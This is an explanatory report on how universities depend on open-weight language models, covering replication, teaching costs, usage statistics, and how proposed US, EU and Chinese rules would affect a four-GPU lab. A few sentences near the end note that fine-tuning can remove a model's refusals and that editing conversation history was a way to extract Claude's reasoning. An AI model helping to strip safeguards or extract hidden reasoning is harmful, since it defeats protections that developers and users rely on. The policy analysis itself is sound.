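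A laboratory with a copy of a model's weights can avoid both kinds of disruption, but only if it is careful. A developer may replace or remove the weights on a public site, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to save their own copy where they can and to record when and where they downloaded it. The same weights can also give slightly different results on different hardware or software, or after someone has reduced their precision to save memory.

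### Which conclusions need open weights

Michaelov and colleagues argue that the choice of model should depend on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. A closed model is fine for an existence proof, which shows only that some system can do a task. If a chatbot passes a difficult exam once, that shows a chatbot can pass it, even if the company changes the model the next day. A closed model can also suggest solutions that people can check themselves, such as a mathematical proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found.

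Most other research on language models makes a stronger claim, for example that one model is better than another at a task, or that a certain kind of training makes models more accurate. These claims are hard to support with a closed model because it might change and because researchers don't know what they are testing. A commercial service's output may depend on hidden instructions, filters, web searches or a calculator as well as the language model, so good results in arithmetic may be due to the calculator.

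Closed services also withhold information that some tests need. To test whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher can describe someone who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something as a substitute, then check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Some APIs report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but these may include neither word. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both long retired, that lets users look up the probability of any word. A researcher can instead ask the model which sentence makes more sense, but this also measures how well it answers questions. Companies train their commercial models intensively to answer questions, so the result may overstate how well these models perform compared with open ones.

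Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models could in principle support evaluations and comparisons, but only if companies fixed these problems, and that studying a closed model's internals is impossible. They recommend open models wherever possible and would let reviewers reject papers that use closed models without addressing the problems. If conferences adopted that rule, even academics who could afford any API would have to rely on open models. One of the ten co-authors works at EleutherAI, which publishes the Pythia models that the paper recommends. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though its points about versions and hidden components are sound.

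The recommendation is too strict for some questions that are better studied with closed models. Finding out what AI can do at its best requires testing the strongest systems, and Miller and colleagues note that these have been closed since GPT-2. Research on how chatbots persuade or mislead the public should test the ones that the public uses. Michaelov and colleagues accept both points in part, but they say it is generally wrong to choose a closed model merely because it reportedly performs better. This undervalues results that are useful for a short time. A hospital deciding this year whether to buy a diagnostic product needs to know how well it works now, and a good test will help even if nobody can repeat it in five years. The hospital might learn very little from tests of weaker open models.

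How much a researcher loses by choosing an open model depends partly on how far it lags behind the newest models. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model about six months older, according to the National Law Review. A six-month lag makes an open model unsuitable for a researcher who wants to warn the public about what the newest models can do in a cyberattack, but it hardly matters to a linguist who studies how models handle grammar.

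### Teaching

A model with one billion weights takes up about two gigabytes, so students can run it on an ordinary laptop. In a course on language models, they can display the probabilities for the next word, switch off part of a layer to see what breaks, or fine-tune the model on a few hundred poems and compare it with the original. None of this is possible with a chatbot's website. The instructor can also reuse the exercise the next year, because the downloaded model will be the same. A course on writing or public policy needs weights much less, because its students mostly study what a model says, and a popular closed chatbot may be a better example for that.

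The City University of New York (CUNY), a public university with 25 campuses and about 225,000 degree-seeking students, uses open models mainly to save money. Its CUNY AI Lab, which provides AI tools to students and staff, runs nearly all of its applications on open-weight models. The exception in July 2026 was Studios, a set of tools that still used Anthropic's Claude, but the lab planned to move it too. Flagship closed models then cost $12 to $30 per million output tokens, while the open models the lab used cost $0.87 to $4.40. If every student generated 100,000 tokens a year, the output alone would cost $675,000 with GPT-5.5, the most expensive closed model in the lab's comparison. It would cost $99,000 with GLM-5.2 and about $20,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest.

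The comparison is a little unfair to the closed models because it leaves out the smaller, cheaper versions their developers sell. The lab also argues that open and closed models are close in quality. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best open model it offered scored 91.2 and the best closed model 94.3. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the same open model scored 62.1, ahead of GPT-5.5 but about seven points behind Claude Opus 4.8. These scores come partly from the developers, and the lab acknowledges that no benchmark measures how useful a model is for everything a university does.

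CUNY buys access to these models from Amazon, Cloudflare and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts, rather than running them on its own machines. Because the weights are public, several companies can offer the same model, which keeps the price down and lets the lab change provider without changing the model. If developers stopped releasing weights, the lab could still offer its students AI, but it would cost more or they would get less of it. Students who examine the internals of models in class would have no similar substitute.

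### What published recipes add

Some research needs a model's training recipe as well as its weights. Miller and colleagues examined eight model families, none of which came with public pretraining data or a full account of how the developer had used it. Their sample therefore leaves out many studies that rely on training recipes, such as those that use Ai2's Olmo models.

Michaelov and colleagues count Olmo, Pythia and SmolLM (a family of small models from Hugging Face) among the most open models available. Because the developers publish their training code, a researcher can train a small model several times from different random starting points to check whether a surprising result recurs or was due to chance.

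A training recipe can also help protect a result if a small model's weights are lost, because a university could use it to train a similar, though not identical, model. Students who have learned how a model works by taking one apart can follow a recipe to train a tiny one themselves.

Academics publish methods as well as use them. In 2021 Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a new task without changing most of its weights. Other papers have cited their work more than 4,000 times. The faster version of GPT-2 in the table above also came from a university. At least seven other papers in the CSET sample used the technique behind it, which works on many other models. Researchers needed one model's weights to develop each method, but anyone can apply the method to another model.

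## Which open models researchers use and who supplies them

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, measured how often researchers across the sciences choose an open model over a closed one, which the CSET sample does not show. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers were doing.

### How many papers use open models

Dunivin, a social scientist at the University of Stuttgart, searched the full text of 21.3 million articles for the names of 98 families of related language models, such as GPT or Llama. Finding a name does not prove that a study used the model. "Solar" nearly always refers to solar energy rather than the language model SOLAR, and a paper may mention GPT-4 only to describe someone else's experiment. Dunivin therefore trained three classifiers to sort the passages. One discarded names that referred to something else. Another kept only passages in which authors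 reported using the model in their own study, and in tests it agreed with the training labels 89% of the time. The last removed disclosures such as a statement that ChatGPT corrected the paper's grammar. About 340,000 papers named a model, and 157,446 of them, published between January 2023 and June 2026, passed these checks.

About 40% of these papers used a single model family, and Dunivin assumes that most of them used the model as a tool for some other purpose. The rest used several families, usually to compare them. An open model's inclusion in a comparison is weak evidence of which model the researchers would rely on, because a thorough comparison includes both open and closed models. The table shows the share of papers from the first half of 2026 that used each family.

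| Family | Developer | Weights | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | OpenAI | Closed | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Mostly open | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | Open | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | Google | Closed | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Open | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google | Open | 1.9% | 14.6% |
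| Mistral | Mistral AI | Mostly open | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | Open | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | Open | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Other open-weight families | Various | Open | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| Any open-weight family | | | 44.0% | 87.2% |

GPT models still lead both groups, though in 2023 they appeared in 80.9% of the papers that used one family. Across both groups, about 72% of the 2026 papers used at least one open-weight family.

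The figure for papers that used several families is probably somewhat too high. One qualifying passage is enough to count a paper as using a model, so each additional model a paper names is another chance to count it by mistake. The 44.0% is also uncertain. Dunivin knew the first or last author's country for only 48,129 of the papers that used one family, and the open-weight share for 2026 among those was 35.8%. But 44.0% is probably closer to the truth, because the smaller set leaves out about 60% of that year's Qwen papers, whose authors had no country listed in the bibliographic database.

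Neither number measures academic dependence exactly. Some of the articles are by company researchers, and Dunivin counts a psychologist who sent questions to Qwen through an API the same way as a computer scientist who retrained it.

### Why other counts give different answers

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found that 78% of the models that scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. They started from 1,629 foundation models of all kinds and collected 522,248 papers that cited them. They used a language model to classify each citation, based on the surrounding sentences, by whether the paper used the cited model, retrained it, or only mentioned it.

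Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Trišović and colleagues count adoptions, so a paper that uses five models adds five to the total. Dunivin's open-weight share for 2026 is about 57% when counted the same way.

The type of model probably explains most of the remaining gap. Image models made up 62% of the use that Trišović and colleagues found, and language models only 25%. The most popular model in computer science, engineering and medicine was ResNet-152, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015 to recognise objects in photographs. A medical researcher can download it and retrain it on her own scans to find tumours. Researchers have made little use of commercial chatbots for this kind of work, and Dunivin's count excludes that work entirely.

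The citation method probably also misses some use of closed models. Trišović and colleagues could trace a model only through the paper that introduced it, and many people who use ChatGPT don't cite one. Their data end in 2024. They did detect the change that Dunivin's early figures show, since use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023, against 24% for open ones. Closed models started from a very low base, but they grew so fast that it would be misleading to quote the 78% as a description of research today.

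In *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research*, Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues (2026) classified 456 papers on language models that appeared between 2023 and 2026 at ICSE, the main software engineering conference. In the research track, 21.2% of the papers relied entirely on commercial models, so nearly four in five used at least one open model. In the industrial practice track, 40.5% relied entirely on commercial models. This fits the idea that academics rely on open models more than companies do, but the comparison is imperfect because more than half of the practice papers had both academic and company authors.

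The same study has mixed evidence on whether poorer groups depend more on open models. Williams and colleagues cite a questionnaire in which more than half of 57 authors were unsure they could keep paying for experiments with commercial models. But among the 2026 papers, those from institutions new to the conference relied entirely on commercial models more often than the others (28.8% against 18.4%). This may be partly because some of the newcomers were companies. Groups without GPUs may also find it easier to pay for an API than to run a model themselves.

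### From Llama to Qwen

Llama was the usual choice until recently. It was the most frequently used model, ahead of GPT, in the conference papers that Hao and colleagues collected for 2022 to 2024. Among the papers in Dunivin's data that used several model families, 58.7% used Llama in 2024 and 41.3% did in 2026.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked the same change in Hugging Face downloads. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million total downloads. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million and Llama 476 million. Qwen's share of new derivatives, the fine-tuned versions of a model that people upload, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

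These numbers include use by companies and hobbyists, and automated programs inflate the download counts by repeatedly fetching the same files. Derivative counts are a better guide to research use, since fine-tuning was the most common reason for needing weights in the CSET sample. Dunivin's figures show a smaller shift in the same direction in published papers.

Qwen is popular partly because its models come in a range of sizes. Models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Each of the six can run on a single GPU. Alibaba kept releasing models that suit a laboratory with four GPUs, while Meta released little after Llama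 4 in April 2025, and no Llama 4 model was small enough for such a laboratory.

The shift has gone much further in China than elsewhere. Dunivin estimated the chance that a 2026 paper using one model family would use each kind of model, adjusting for date and research area. Papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model and a 15.0% chance of using an open-weight model from another country. For papers with no visible link to China, the chances were 9.2% and 18.5%. The total chance of using an open model was therefore about half for papers from Chinese institutions and about 28% for those with no visible link to China, most of which still used a closed model.

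Dunivin concludes that valuing openness is not why researchers adopt open models. If it were, Chinese groups should favour Llama and Mistral more than other groups do, and they don't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese group that wanted an open model for replication would already have Qwen, which may also handle Chinese text better, and would have no reason to pick Llama. Dunivin acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effects of price, performance, language and access.

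Some researchers clearly choose open models because of cost. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to score scientific articles against the criteria of Britain's national research assessment, because sending that much text to a paid service would have cost too much. A cheap enough closed model would have done just as well.

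### Why companies release weights, and why they stop

Four companies, Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and Google, supplied about 80% of the open models in the 2026 papers that used a single model family. Alibaba alone supplied half. The open models available to academics therefore depend largely on a few companies' commercial decisions.

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, has said of giving models away, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a September 2026 essay from the analyst firm RedMonk, explains how companies that do so recover the cost. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models. Alibaba and Google can draw customers to their cloud services, and Google and Meta can fund models from advertising profits. DeepSeek and Moonshot are betting on future growth, and the Chinese state supports its developers, partly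 through an $8 billion investment fund. Dunivin adds that a free model can weaken competitors who charge for access to theirs. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft are clients of RedMonk, but its account doesn't obviously favour them.

None of these motives has much to do with universities, and companies often change their release policies. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and released GPT-OSS in 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba first kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed, then released a version with 27 billion weights under a standard open-source licence and one with 2.4 trillion under a restrictive licence.

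Meta has changed its approach to open release twice. After building its reputation in open models with Llama, it launched Muse Spark in spring 2026 as a closed model and described it as unsuitable for open release. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that compression cuts the memory the model needs from over 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it can run on one consumer GPU. On 15 October Meta published the weights of a much larger model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Its strongest Muse models remain available only through its own services, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

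CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI. Competition with China is at least as likely a reason for Meta to release open models. Meta presented Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, and when Zuckerberg released Glimmer he complained that American developers face restrictions on training data that foreign ones do not.

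The smaller release is probably more useful to most university groups. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. It uses only 42 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster, but the computer still has to hold all the weights in memory. Even at one byte per weight, that takes 816 gigabytes, or eleven H100s, while a typical academic project has four GPUs. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) explains that Meta suggests running the model on two Apple Mac Studio computers, which can have up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Several companies also offer the model through an API.

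When a company stops releasing weights, researchers keep the models they already have, so the effect is gradual, and how quickly they notice depends on the field. Trišović and colleagues found that the average model was between three and six years old when scientists published work that used it. If Meta closes its next model, a group that studies the behaviour of current chatbots will notice within a year, while a group that uses a 2015 image model will hardly notice.

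Fully open models such as Ai2's Olmo and the Swiss Apertus depend less on these commercial decisions, but few researchers use them as their main model. They fall into Dunivin's group of other open-weight families, which appeared in 7.0% of the 2026 papers that used one family and in 31.2% of those that used several. The group also includes older models and those from smaller companies, so the share of fully open models must be lower. These shares understate the value of fully open models for studies of training data.

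Relying on the market leader carries its own risks for universities outside China. In July 2026 the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Academics who moved from GPT to Qwen still depend on a supplier that a government could interfere with.

### Which fields depend on open models

Most academics do not use open models directly in their published work. Trişović and colleagues estimate that in 2024 about 1.5% of all scientific publications used or retrained a foundation model of any kind. The share was 38% in linguistics, 19% in computer science, 4.3% in engineering and 1% or less in medicine and physics. These shares have surely grown since, but the order of the fields may not have changed much.

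Linguistics and computer science depend most on model weights. More than 40% of the papers in these two fields that adopted a foundation model also retrained it. Computer scientists also wrote most of the papers in Dunivin's data, including about 71% of those that used several model families. Among academics, governments are most likely to ask computer scientists about the risks of open models, so the experts on this question have more at stake than a typical professor.

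Chemistry and biology are probably less dependent on open models than they look. Nearly 90% of the models that chemists adopted were open, but more than half of those adoptions were of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. Only 13% of the chemistry papers retrained the model they used, and many chemists could do the same work through a reliable online service. In medicine, 45% of the papers that adopted a model retrained it, so doctors who analyse images do need weights, but mostly those of small, old models that many people have already saved.

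Researchers depend least on open models when they use a chatbot to read or sort text. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), a guide to using language models to analyse interviews and similar material, notes that closed models such as Gemini and Claude are still widely used, particularly through consumer websites, and that some researchers lack the computers to run open models themselves. Researchers doing this kind of work may value privacy and replication, but most would continue without open models.

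Even in software engineering, where open models are common, researchers differ greatly in how much they use them. Among ICSE papers written entirely at American institutions, 25.0% used only open models, 34.7% used only commercial ones, and 40.3% used both. For papers written entirely at Chinese institutions, the figures were 34.1%, 9.9% and 56.0%. Without open models, the American researchers who used only open models would have had to start again with a different model or drop the project, those who used both would have lost part of their comparison, and those who used only commercial models would have lost nothing.

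## What each kind of restriction would take from a university lab

Few proposals would stop the release of every open model. Each proposal has a trigger, such as a model's size, its country of origin, or the publication of a training method, and a university's loss depends mostly on whether the trigger applies to the models it uses. One example is a lab with four H100 GPUs that fine-tunes models of 7 to 70 billion weights. It has better equipment than most academic groups, but its choice of models is typical.

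### What fits on four GPUs

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the memory a model takes up is easy to work out:

7 billion weights × 2 bytes = 14 GB

70 billion weights × 2 bytes = 140 GB

2 trillion weights × 2 bytes = 4,000 GB, or 4 TB

Four H100s have 320 GB of memory. Running a model takes a fifth more memory than its weights alone, so the lab can run one with up to about 133 billion weights. Cutting the precision to four bits per weight raises the limit to about 530 billion, usually with some loss of quality.

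| Weights in the model | Size at 16 bits | H100s needed to run it | Size at 4 bits | H100s needed to run it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 | 3.5 GB | 1 |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 1 | 16 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 3 | 35 GB | 1 |
| 2 trillion | 4 TB | 60 | 1 TB | 15 |

At $25,000 each, 60 H100s would cost $1.5 million before the lab bought any servers to put them in.

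Fine-tuning takes much more memory if the lab retrains every weight. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight: four for a precise copy of the weight, four for the latest calculated adjustment, and eight for two running averages that steady the adjustments. A 7-billion-weight model then takes 112 GB, or two H100s, and a 70-billion-weight model takes 1.12 TB, or 14 H100s. Labs reduce this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. If the frozen weights are stored at four bits each, a 70-billion-weight model fits on one H100. The frozen weights of a 2-trillion-weight model would still fill 13 H100s.

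### Size and cost thresholds

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have regulated models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. The developer would also have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut down every copy under its control. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

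Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold, to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. The lab can do about 1.4 × 10²² operations in 100 days, so it would need nearly 2,000 years to reach 10²⁶ with a model of its own. SB 53, which California adopted instead in 2025, keeps the compute threshold. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but still lets them release weights.

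The federal government also chose a threshold that spared open models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* described the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put export controls on the weights of certain closed models. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

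China's proposal matters more because it would apply to open-weight developers. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, along with key checkpoints, source code, architecture designs, and technology for faster training and use.

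Accounts differ on which models this covers. Closer readings of the draft agree that a model needs to meet only one criterion. National Law Review (2026) lists three: at least 10²⁶ operations, at least two trillion weights, or a top-ten place in specified public evaluations at the time of export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead described the models as those in a global top ten, or those with at least two trillion weights that were also trained on "important data" (broadly, data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety). Under that description, a huge model trained on ordinary web pages could escape the size test. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, explains that the rule on "important data" is a separate entry with its own exceptions.

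ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, worked out which models meet each test. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest had reached about a fifth of that. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 had more than two trillion weights: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Our lab could not run any of the four on its own machines.

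The top-ten test is much less predictable. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and how often people call the model through an API, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. A model of 30 billion weights could conceivably qualify by leading a table of efficient models. This is the only one of the three tests that could apply to a model the lab uses.

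Even then, the lab might lose only a little time. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including the copies of Kimi K3 and Qwen that people can download today. A first release does not count as already public, as National Law Review points out, but the ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source releases. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that a ministry spokesperson said such exports could go ahead upon registration.

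Nobody knows yet how automatic these licences would be. Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. Its automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, a wait that would barely affect a four-month research project. Colville also warns that officials could later use the system to delay or block releases. They have done something similar with rare earths, where slow licensing severely disrupted international supply in 2025.

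The public consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. One part is already in force, and since 16 October exporters have had to register listed technologies with the ministry before exporting them, though registration does not need approval.

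Labs outside China could use a restricted model through an API without they or the developer needing a licence. But a foreign cloud company needs the weights to host the model, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) confirms that the controls would cover deploying a restricted model on infrastructure abroad. If the developer did not publish the weights, universities that buy access from American hosts, as CUNY does, would probably have to wait for a licence or send their data to the developer.

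### Bans by country of origin

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The text does not mention downloads, but "importing" technology could easily include them. It would also ban Americans from doing AI research with many Chinese organisations. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

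The Trump administration has considered narrower measures. In July 2026 it favoured bans on particular models over a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were discussing a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Officials had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over the matter.

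Some expected the government to add more Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A listing would probably have little direct effect on the lab, because it restricts what Americans send to a company. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025, and an American public university still listed a price for its students to use GLM-5.2 in 2026. Treasury sanctions, which the Treasury Secretary threatened in July, could prohibit many more dealings with a developer.

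Zhou also lists procurement bans among the measures the United States is using. These can keep Chinese models off government computers, and they might apply to public universities, depending on how officials define a government body. A private university would be unaffected unless a grant carried the same condition.

A ban that covered downloads would disrupt the lab's work much more than a threshold would. The lab would lose access to Qwen, the open model family that researchers use most. It could switch to Google's Gemma, Olmo 3, GPT-OSS or Meta's Muse Glimmer and continue most of its work, but it would have to repeat experiments. Rerunning a month of fine-tuning on four GPUs would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour, and a doctoral student would have to adjust the settings to the new model and check the results again. The new results would also be harder to compare with earlier papers.

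Researchers can't substitute other models when they test Chinese models for hidden weaknesses or political bias, or when they replicate a published study of Qwen. A sensible ban would exempt this work, since officials presumably want someone to do it.

Legislators would also have to decide what counts as Chinese. Cursor's American developer built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and the lab may have years of models it fine-tuned from Qwen. A ban on importing new models would not affect these, but a ban on using Chinese technology might force the lab to stop using its own models. Either ban would apply mainly in the United States, so a lab in Germany could continue as before, except in joint projects with Americans.

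### Liability for altered copies

Lawmakers can hold either the original developer or whoever altered the model responsible for harm that altered copies cause. SB 1047 mostly held the original developer responsible. Someone who fine-tuned a regulated model became its new developer only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million on the work. Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care that altered versions did not create unreasonable risks.

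Four H100s running for 100 days cost about $19,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, around one five-hundredth of that limit, so the bill's duties would not have applied to the lab. The risk to the lab was that a developer held responsible for other people's changes to its model might stop publishing weights or forbid fine-tuning in the licence.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, by contrast, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties for that modification if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, so the lowest threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The lab's entire 100-day compute budget is less than half of that.

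A rule without a minimum would be much worse for universities. Because even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, a student who uploaded a model fine-tuned on medical notes might be liable for a use she never foresaw. Most universities would require legal approval before anyone uploaded a model, and some would forbid uploads. The lab could still use other people's weights, but it could no longer easily share its own.

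### Testing before release

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce serious risks, even if they release the weights openly. The largest Chinese models exceed this threshold but fall below the compute threshold in China's own draft.

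Some of the lab's models are not far below the line. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six operations per weight for each token. Olmo 3's 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens give:

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a tenth of the EU threshold. A model with 70 billion weights would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion. The developer does the testing and pays for it, but the lab would have to wait for the model. The wait would do little harm if the lab already has a slightly older model.

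Testing can also change what the developer releases. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu, took another approach with GLM-5.3 in August, reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the weights.

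If a developer left material about hacking out of a model's training, most academics would not notice, but a group that studies software defence would. The group could not easily undo the change. Fine-tuning can remove a refusal, but to add the missing knowledge the group would have to collect the material and train the model on it.

A general duty to test every release, including fine-tuned versions, would make the lab a regulated developer. None of the proposals above goes that far. If one did, small non-profit developers such as Ai2 would be burdened most, because they release many models and earn little from them.

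### Limits on publishing methods

A lab can benefit from methods developed on models too large for it to run. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model with 671 billion weights, and a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. Within days, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at Berkeley reported that they had reproduced part of the effect in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model for less than $30. A limit on publishing the method would have prevented this, even if Qwen had remained available.

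China's draft comes closest to such a limit. It covers architecture designs and technology for training and running a model if the model meets one of the three tests. R1 was far too small to meet the size test, but it might well have met the ranking test. Methods that academics develop on their own small models fall outside this part of the draft.

The exemption for published papers protects methods that are already public, but it is less clear how the rules treat a Chinese company's first paper on a covered method. The ministry's list of cases for automatic licences includes open-source releases and joint research that uses overseas resources, but not first publication in a journal or at a conference. Officials may treat a paper as a form of open-sourcing. Until they confirm this, a cautious company could publish the weights and leave the training method out of the paper.

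Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that makes models faster and cheaper to run. Colville thinks it could need a licence because it accelerates a DeepSeek model that ranked first for use on OpenRouter. Chinese state media reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If DeepInfer was among those releases, the paperwork took less than a week. But officials had good reason to treat two famous companies well in the first days of a contested policy, so a small developer might wait longer.

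### The losses opponents expect to follow

Opponents of thresholds often accept that a university can't run the models the thresholds cover, but argue that the rules will eventually affect smaller models. They expect developers to stop releasing weights altogether, governments to lower the thresholds, and small models distilled from large ones to disappear.

Developers have sometimes withheld weights because of regulation. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence for the versions that process images excluded people living in the EU and companies based there. The smaller text-only models remained available to Europeans. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute there was about using personal data for training. Researchers can therefore lose access to a model because of legal uncertainty, even when no law forbids its release.

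The evidence from China is mixed. Ding and Anderson report that after the October draft, Alibaba unveiled a new flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. The draft may have been the reason, but Alibaba had kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed at first, before the draft appeared, and it has commercial reasons to charge for its best model. ChinaTalk points out that companies also have an incentive to publish models before the rules take effect, because those models will be exempt.

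American chip controls may reduce the supply of open models more than any release rule. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with computing equivalent to more than about 750 H100s. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. GLM-5.5, which had been due in November, was already late. The smallest models need far less computing, so they should be the least affected.

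The fear that thresholds will fall has less support so far. The figure of 10²⁶ operations appeared in President Biden's executive order of 2023, in the Diffusion Rule, in SB 53 and now in the Chinese draft. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but a model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to be covered. China's commerce ministry has promised to take outdated technology off its list, according to IT之家's transcript of its answers to reporters. A fixed threshold will catch more large models as developers build bigger ones, such as the models of 5 to 10 trillion weights that Alibaba plans, but this doesn't bring a 7-billion-weight model any closer to the threshold.

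Governments are more likely to abandon size as a criterion than to lower the size threshold. Newsom objected in his veto message that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. If he is right, a rule based on tested abilities would make more sense than one based on size, and it could cover a 30-billion-weight model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. China's ranking test already works partly this way. A lab that is safe from today's thresholds could therefore reasonably worry about the rules that replace them.

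Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, and many good small models were trained partly this way. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train six smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, and published them all. A developer can do this without releasing the large model. Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes Gemma, and Meta used the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models it published. A threshold that blocked the release of only the largest models would still allow distillation, as long as regulators did not count the small model as a copy of the large one.

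Universities would lose some ability to distil large models. With the weights, a researcher can use the probabilities that the large model gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than its final answer. Without the weights, she has to rely on an API, and the leading American companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic made distillation harder in October 2026 by preventing users from modifying a conversation's history, which was one way to extract Claude's reasoning.

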